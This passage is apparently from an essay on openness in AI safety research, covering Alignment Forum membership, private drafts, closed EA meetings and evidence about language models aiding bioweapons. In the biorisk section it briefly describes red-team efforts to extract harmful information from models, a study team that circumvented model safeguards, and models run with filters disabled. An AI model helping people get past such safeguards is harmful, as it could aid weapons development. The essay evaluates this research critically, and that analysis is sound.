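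## Invitation-only forums, private documents and closed meetings

Rules like Conjecture's govern what researchers may publish, but many outsiders first find that they simply can't join the forums, read the drafts or attend the meetings where researchers exchange ideas. Most of these restrictions have purposes other than keeping dangerous research secret, such as keeping the quality of discussion high, letting people speak candidly or saving time, though critics often treat them as part of the same system. Even MIRI held its closed retreats largely so that people would think more freely.

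### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, officially launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's reference page *AI Alignment Forum*. Anyone can read it, but the site's *Welcome & FAQ!* says that only about 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review. Members can also promote other people's posts from LessWrong, whose team runs both sites. The team usually offers membership only after several existing members are excited about a person's work. Working on alignment professionally does not qualify someone.

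Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply, so restricting membership hides nothing and would be useless against an information hazard. The restriction is meant to help busy researchers find posts that are likely to be worth reading.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student reported applying for membership three times since 2020 without ever receiving an answer. The student and Owen Shen, who was already a member, had written a review of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. Shen could post it, but the student could not reply to comments on it, which an administrator later called a bug. The student learned how membership worked only because Shen knew a moderator. Moderators suggested posting on LessWrong first, but the student's academic followers would have seen LessWrong as a forum about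 rationality. The student said that people applying for professorships still avoided mentioning AI safety in their job talks, and the student feared that academics would take the field even less seriously if they heard about the forum's rules.

The administrator apologized and explained that the team did not answer applications, but looked at them when it next decided whom to invite. Before the launch, researchers had told the team almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open forum, because most open forums are so poor. The administrator also argued that closed discussion is normal in universities, and that hardly any academic field holds so much of its discussion in public.

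The student answered that academic discussion is open in the sense that matters, because anyone can submit a paper to a conference and join the discussion if reviewers accept it. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum.

The Alignment Forum is unusually open to readers but was unusually hard for a stranger to join. Conference reviewers may reject most submissions, but they judge the paper, whereas the forum's team judged whether it trusted the person. *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* suggests several routes, including being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work and coming to an event whose attendees the team thinks should be members. Merton's universalism, which asks scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria, rules out selecting people this way.

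The forum fixed part of the problem with a simple change: since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly. Posts appear on LessWrong while the team reviews them, and the team promises a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection.

### Arguments lost in private drafts

Many alignment researchers circulate drafts as Google Docs that only invited people can read. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a LessWrong user who had received several such invitations wrote that the drafts often had ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, including comments from people who almost never wrote in public. Much of this discussion never reached other readers, because authors left objections out of the finished article if they disagreed with them or had no room for them.

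Most of the answers were about candour. People can make half-formed remarks in a private draft without strangers attacking the wording, and employees can speak without seeming to represent their organization. One author preferred to make embarrassing mistakes where they wouldn't be archived. He also said he usually knew who would give the best criticism of a piece, and that those people put in more effort when they knew he would reply. Others liked being able to comment on a particular line. One person mentioned information hazards, but only in passing, in a list that also included reputation and semi-secret information.

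These are good reasons for keeping an early draft private, and academics do the same. However, the author picks the critics. He may choose the people most likely to improve the argument, but he is less likely to think of somebody who would reject its starting point.

Private drafts don't make everyone candid. The user who raised the question found them more stressful than public forums, because a foolish comment might stop the invitations. This user had seen a couple of important drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for access. Someone who worries about not being invited back has a reason to withhold their most fundamental objection.

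One defender replied that a reviewer could always make a private comment public. A member of the LessWrong team answered that people don't do this, and that reminding them would not change their incentives. He suggested a tool that would let an author publish a draft's comments along with the finished text. This would preserve reviewers' objections, though reviewers who expected publication might be less frank.

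The lost comments matter most to people outside the author's circle, who can't come across a private document by chance. Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* recommends discussing anything that isn't sensitive in public, mainly because search engines let strangers find the discussion. More than half of those who answered a question about how they had discovered Felicifia, a philosophy forum, said they had found it through Google rather than through friends.

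### Meetings of leaders

Effective altruism's leaders have met privately every year since 2016. The event began as the Leaders Forum, became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and has been the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022, according to the EA Forum. "Meta" refers to work that builds the movement itself rather than work on a cause such as AI safety or global health.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Meta Coordination Forum and has published a fair amount about it. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) named 31 of the 43 people who planned to attend; the others preferred not to be listed. CEA consulted two of the attendees about whom to invite and took suggestions from the first people it invited. The programme included expert briefings, discussion of disputed questions about strategy, and a session to decide who would take on which projects. CEA stressed that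 the meeting made no collective decisions. It also admitted that it might have an interest in playing down the event's importance, because doing so would reduce scrutiny.

CEA also surveyed the wider community before the meeting. Only 36 people responded, and Michel Justen, one of the organizers, later wished he had publicized the survey more. After the meeting, CEA published a long summary of invitees' responses to a separate survey. It had also promised a public list of projects that nobody had taken on, but dropped the idea because the earlier reports had attracted little attention and the staff were busy. This explanation was probably honest, but the list would have been the most useful item for outsiders.

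The 2024 meeting brought 39 people together near Santa Cruz, California, to discuss the movement's public image and funding. When a commenter on CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) asked what the group thought the biggest challenges were, an organizer explained that attendees had named public image and funding. In the comments on CEA's *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024), one reader complained that nobody had asked the community what the meeting should discuss, and another said they missed the previous year's detailed reports. An organizer answered that CEA had deliberately chosen the topics without a public consultation, though it was not confident that this was right, and that a narrow agenda had made the meeting more productive.

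The meetings exist for coordination, candour and the convenience of having the people who run organizations in one place, not to contain information hazards. CEA also listed new funding leads among the results in 2024, so an organization whose leader did not attend may have missed possible funding. In 2023 the heads of large national groups complained that nobody on the public list represented them. One person suggested that these groups elect a delegate or that CEA pick somebody at random.

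A larger meeting for people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) tried harder to invite people from outside the usual circle. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (2023) had about 160 places. A committee of eight chose some of the guests, and the organizers also asked about 25 people to recommend others who were less well known. CEA had found that the people who gained most from such events were often those with the fewest existing connections, which suggests that places given to familiar names are often less useful.

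The forum, the drafts and the meetings overlap. Oliver Habryka helped launch the Alignment Forum and was on the list for the 2023 leaders' meeting, and attending certain events could lead to membership of the forum. Critics who see a single system are wrong about its purpose, but someone with no contacts in the field may well be excluded from all three.

### What people inside the field say

In 2024 FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 people in the field conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose them "pseudo-randomly", looking for people who were senior, easy to reach, and varied in opinion and background. They included FAR AI's founder, Adam Gleave, but nobody from MIRI, whose staff were unavailable.

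When the interviewer asked whether the community had made any big mistakes, eight of the 17 said it was too insular. They did not all mean the same thing:

- Two regretted that the field had dismissed people who work on AI's present harms, such as discrimination.
- Two wanted more contact with universities.
- Two thought that researchers trained in mathematics and computing undervalued other disciplines.
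- Two objected to jargon, such as "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe, which can put off newcomers and sound cultish.

The other nine did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview. However, the question invited criticism, and the sample is small and far from random. The interviews show that insularity is a common complaint among people who take the risks seriously, so an organization can't dismiss it as hostility from outside.

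Only a small part of the complaint concerned secret research. Ajeya Cotra, one of those interviewed, thought that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive, and that secrecy was a sign of weak results. Secret work gets little feedback from people with other perspectives, and a group with an impressive result would be more tempted to share it. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for years, and it was excellent. Richard Ngo had a broader worry, that secrecy combined with raising money, recruiting students and seeking influence in governments made outsiders distrust the field, because they can't easily tell whether its stated motives are the real ones.

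Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied what the centre calls the AI safety field's "epistemic culture", meaning its shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one community whose recruitment and research support each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same circle, get a job through it and then write for its forums.

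This explains how a field can become closed without anybody deciding to close it. But Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community and did not compare it in depth with others. Many young fields recruit through reading groups and personal contacts, so their study can't show how unusual AI safety is, or whether its insularity has led it to wrong conclusions.

### Why researchers skip academic venues

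Some researchers gave David Krueger three reasons for skipping academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to write them. None of these reasons concerns dangerous information. A group that stays out of journals because writing papers is tedious should not get the same credit as one that is withholding dangerous information.

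Speed is a better argument for bypassing peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Most machine-learning researchers now post papers online before review, but they can still read what others have published, so speed doesn't excuse ignorance of earlier work.

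Transformer reports that this ignorance wastes researchers' time. Academics who study how computers process language complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability did not engage with mainstream venues and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The complaint is plausible, but Transformer does not name any rediscovered method or estimate the time lost. Academics also have some incentive to say that newcomers should cite them.

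A subtler risk is that members of a close group interpret evidence in the same way. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems with ape-language studies from 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language saw more of it than was there. The researchers noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers on scheming, and warned of groupthink. They wanted stronger evidence because they took the danger of scheming seriously.

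### When less communication helps

The strongest defence of closed spaces comes from the philosophy of science. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses computer simulations to show that scientists can do better when they hear less from one another.

In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one, which may be better or worse. In each round, each scientist uses the method she thinks is better, then revises her opinion after seeing the results of the people she is in contact with. Even if the new method is better, it may have an early run of bad luck, and if everyone hears about it, they may all go back to the old method. Nobody then tests the new one, so they get no evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups in which everyone saw all the results settled on a method sooner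 than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, but they settled on the wrong method more often.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose the old method works half the time. The new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the truth is 60%. A group starts out 75% confident that the new method is better, so the odds are 3 to 1. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Once failures outnumber successes by three, the odds are

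3 / 1.5³ ≈ 0.89,

which is a confidence of 47%, and the group gives up. The chance that it ever reaches this point, although the new method really is better, is

(0.4 / 0.6)³ ≈ 30%.

Suppose five researchers take turns testing the method and share every result immediately. They all see the same evidence, so the chance that they all give up is still 30%. If they work separately, each has a 30% chance of giving up, but the chance that all five do is only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

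| Who tests the new method | Chance that everyone wrongly abandons it |
|---|---|
| One researcher | 30% |
| Five who share every result at once | 30% |
| Two separate groups | 9% |
| Five separate groups | 0.2% |

Groups that don't share results duplicate work. If the new method were the worse one, the five who share results would drop it after a combined 15 trials on average, while five separate groups would run a combined 75.

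Zollman later applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory was right, but it did not recover until the 1980s. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, limited Zollman's result by finding that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data and a small difference between the methods. Otherwise it mostly slows people down. Alignment research may well have been a hard problem in this sense, at least when the field was tiny.

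### Many groups or one

Zollman's result is a reason to have many separate groups. People in a single close-knit group, who all read the same drafts and go to the same meetings, behave much like the five who share every result at once. They reach an answer quickly, but they tend to settle on it too early. If they also ignore outsiders, someone who kept testing the idea they abandoned can't bring them back to it.

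Defenders can answer that the whole of AI safety is one group within a larger science and that, in the terms of the example, two groups are much safer than one. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Separation from the mainstream plausibly kept the idea alive, since many early researchers would probably have dropped it if they had depended on academic approval. Computer science students now compete to study the subject.

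But the separate groups help each other only if they eventually compare results. The Alignment Forum lets outsiders read its members' findings but makes it harder for them to reply. A private draft does more damage, because the objections that led people to reject an idea stay in the document, where other groups can't learn from them. The model also depends on bad ideas failing when people test them, but theories about AI systems that don't exist yet may go untested for years, and in that time separation protects bad ideas as well as good ones.

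Groups that look separate may not be independent either. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on preparing for powerful AI. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He may be wrong about the research, but if a few funders' opinions can move that many people at once, adding organizations will not provide the variety that Zollman's argument depends on.

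Zollman also found that stubbornness can keep scientists from agreeing too soon, just as limited communication can. If some scientists start with strong opinions and give them up slowly, they keep testing an unpopular idea even when everyone can see everyone's results. But if stubborn scientists also communicate poorly, they disagree for too long. AI safety has always had stubborn people, so it could probably open more of its discussions without causing premature agreement.

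## Biological risk: withheld evidence and a planned disclosure

Closed forums and private drafts mainly affect people who want to take part in AI safety research, but withheld evidence affects everybody when the people who hold it are asking for new laws. In 2023 AI developers and biosecurity researchers warned that language models could help people make biological weapons, but they kept much of their evidence secret because they thought the details were dangerous.

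### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in using biology to do harm require expert knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) reported that existing models could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a private briefing. He said the officials and researchers who had already been briefed all found the results disquieting.

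Amodei wanted Congress to require developers to test new models and meet set standards before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. Senators of both parties were alarmed about AI, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI* (2023).

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave a little more detail the next day. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of the company's model. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, though the effect was probably still small. But the same post listed measuring that speedup, for example against a search engine, as a future experiment. Its most important claim therefore rested on expert judgment, and outsiders could not examine the evidence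 behind it.

Anthropic had good reason to withhold the conversations, since a list of the questions a model answered well would save an attacker time. But it also left out how many experts took part and how they scored the answers, details that seem unlikely to have helped an attacker much. Amodei's offer of private briefings was better than nothing, but few senators could judge whether a virologist had drawn the right conclusion. The offer resembled Admiral Inman's suggestion in 1980 that Congress rely on members who had seen the NSA's secret evidence.

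The warning soon reached the White House. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Vice President Kamala Harris on "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She spoke two days after an executive order called for guardrails on using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Officials and companies also cited the danger as a reason for caution about open models, which anyone can download and modify.

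### The missing comparison

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly.

1a3orn wanted evidence that a model gives people information they can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in the laboratory work, a better-informed attacker is only slightly more dangerous.

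Apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, the evidence traced back mostly to one experiment, in which students without advanced scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave alarming answers, but no group of students had tried the same task with only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, had just published a second experiment with the same gap, in which it tested an open model after removing the safeguards. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, claimed that the model could guide a user well "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A reader objected that anyone who could do that must already be an expert.

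A SecureBio researcher accepted much of this criticism. The team had considered adding a search-engine group but decided against it, and the researcher agreed that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk to the public from non-experts. The researcher still defended the paper's main point about future models. A good model can act as a cheap tutor, explaining an experiment and answering follow-up questions, so it may help even when every fact is already in a library.

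1a3orn's argument about motives was weaker. Open Philanthropy had funded most of the groups involved, and 1a3orn suggested that it might have funded research that could only support its existing views. Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, and that the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded having given too little attention to the difference between current and future models.

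A SecureBio employee argued in the same discussion that critics should remember that people in the field often have evidence they think too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that someone could misread a secret example and that such errors would be hard to catch. The reply was that an organization that wants laws passed on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, funding and bias, and should pay trusted opponents to work with it. This demanding standard seems right, because people who withhold their best evidence are asking everyone else to rely on their judgment, and so should make that judgment as easy to test as they can.

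### Two studies with comparison groups

RAND, an American policy research institute, soon ran the missing comparison. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (RAND, 2023) described preliminary work in October 2023, and *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the full results in January 2024. Twelve teams of three people posed as attackers, and each team wrote a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, each a different one. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security scored the plans' feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9.

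Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64). No plan was good enough to work. However, the study was small and could have missed a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model, calculated from the published scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

The people on a team mattered more than whether they had a model. Three extra teams, all with models, tackled one of the scenarios. Two had little experience of biology or language models and wrote the worst and third-worst of all fifteen plans. The other team, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, wrote the best. Mouton and colleagues credited this mostly to careful reading of published research. The judges also didn't formally discuss that team's plan, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores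 by more than half a point on average.

The same month, OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, a larger test using its model GPT-4. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it did include a comparison with people using only the internet, which the earlier experiments lacked.

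People who had doubted the warnings could overstate these results in turn. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, but thought it might go too far because the teams had only written plans. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum handled the news well, explaining in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* that it seemed important to publicize the negative result after sharing earlier claims in the movement's monthly newsletter.

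### A trial with 153 novices

A written plan is weak evidence of whether someone can carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using language models.

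The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of those with models did (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%), a result that hardly anyone had expected.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

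The experts overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much the models would help. They may have had excellent reasons for their forecasts, but it took an experiment to show they were wrong. This matters for the argument about secrecy because a company that reports that experts found its private results alarming is asking the public to trust the same kind of judgment.

The trial had too few successes to rule out an effect from the models. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% in the other group. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

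They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that a person with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate handicap) to 2.62 (a large advantage). People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though some of those leads were small.

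The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues' claim that models improved performance on this task is slightly stronger than their main analysis supports (*p* = 0.059), though the model group did finish about six days sooner.

Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. In the DNA assembly task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. Better models could correct such mistakes, so part of the reassuring result may not last.

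### What the trial can't settle

The trial gives little support to the more alarming forecasts of 2023. It took place in the summer of 2025, two years into Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast, and used models with their safety filters switched off. But he had warned about a wider range of people than complete beginners, and a model may help a trained biologist who can spot its errors much more than it helps a novice.

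The trial doesn't show that current systems are safe either. The models it used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in how to use a model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis.

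Other assessments are mixed. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reported a small controlled study in which its latest model gave novices some help with planning, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In September 2025 Anthropic said it prioritized biological weapons because the consequences could be so severe. Severe consequences are a reason to take precautions even when an attack is unlikely, but they aren't evidence that models make one more likely.

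Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the danger has already grown. They think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly learn only by doing. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed difficult chemistry to build a bomb. One determined man is weak evidence about how often people succeed, but the trial partly supports them because more than half of the novices without a model managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge.

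People are also changing how they use models. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, expects AI agents to run specialized biological software for people and explain the results in ordinary language. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that most of this software is freely available and has no safeguards. A trial in which novices ask a chatbot for advice can't test the effects of this kind of use.

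### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*. They warned of the danger of mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist, and argued that nobody should create them.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to respond to it. Adamala and her colleagues feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no reliable way to stop the spread. They thought making such an organism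 was at least a decade away and would take a large investment.

The group had worked through the problem together before going public. It included immunologists, ecologists and plant disease specialists as well as biosecurity researchers. Some members, including Adamala, had hoped to create mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal by signing. The group released a technical report of about 300 pages with the article and called for wider discussion in 2025.

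This follows much of the advice from the unilateralist's curse, and the members who had wanted to build mirror cells had a reason to look for flaws in the argument. But anyone who remained unconvinced would presumably not have signed, so the group was limited to people who ended up agreeing. The long report partly made up for this by letting other scientists check the reasoning.

Disclosure also made sense because nobody can secretly warn every laboratory and funder whose work might contribute to a mirror bacterium. Well-meaning scientists might have brought one closer through a series of projects that each looked harmless. A lone attacker could do little with the idea, since building the bacterium would take many specialists and years of funding. The debate over mirror bacteria began while stopping was still easy, unlike the horsepox dispute, which began after the experiment was finished.

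The biologists drew attention to a possible catastrophe to gain time to prevent it, and accepted the risk that someone might one day pursue it as a result. Anthropic faced a different choice in 2023 because people were already using its models, and a detailed account of the models' most dangerous answers might have helped someone cause harm immediately. Anthropic could not have published nearly everything, as the biologists did, but it could have published much more about how it reached its conclusions.

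### What a group can publish instead

The later studies show how much a group can reveal without giving away anything dangerous. RAND withheld the attack plans but published outlines of its scenarios, its scoring scale and each team's scores. A reader can tell from these that the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. RAND did not name the two models, which spared their developers some embarrassment but prevented others from repeating the test on the same models or checking whether a developer had fixed a problem.

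Hong and colleagues designed their study to avoid most of the conflict. Participants used harmless materials, and the tasks would not yield a dangerous product even when combined, so the researchers could describe the work openly. They registered their main question before the trial began and their analysis before they knew who had been in which group, and they published the code. They also disclosed changes to the plan, which lets readers judge whether the changes matter. For example, they lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended but before they learned which participants had used models.

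An advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security considered the risks of publishing the trial and approved publication. It makes sense to have specialists judge the hazard, but two of the funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Nothing suggests that they influenced the results, and the funders had no authority over the design. Still, a board that decides whether the public sees evidence about AI companies would be more convincing if their industry body had no seat on it.

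When even the method is too sensitive to publish, reviewers can examine it in private and publish their verdict. In 2023, Anthropic itself called for impartial third parties to run national security tests, as outside testers now do for models' hacking skills. The reviewers should include somebody who doubts the claim, and they could state what kind of information they saw and what they were not allowed to see.

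A group that makes a forecast from secret evidence can also say in advance what would prove it wrong. Amodei gave a period of two to three years but no test of whether models had filled in "all the missing pieces", so people can still argue about whether he was right. He could have given an independent body a list of tasks and said how well he expected people to do on them with and without a model. The body could then have run the test and published the score while keeping the tasks secret.
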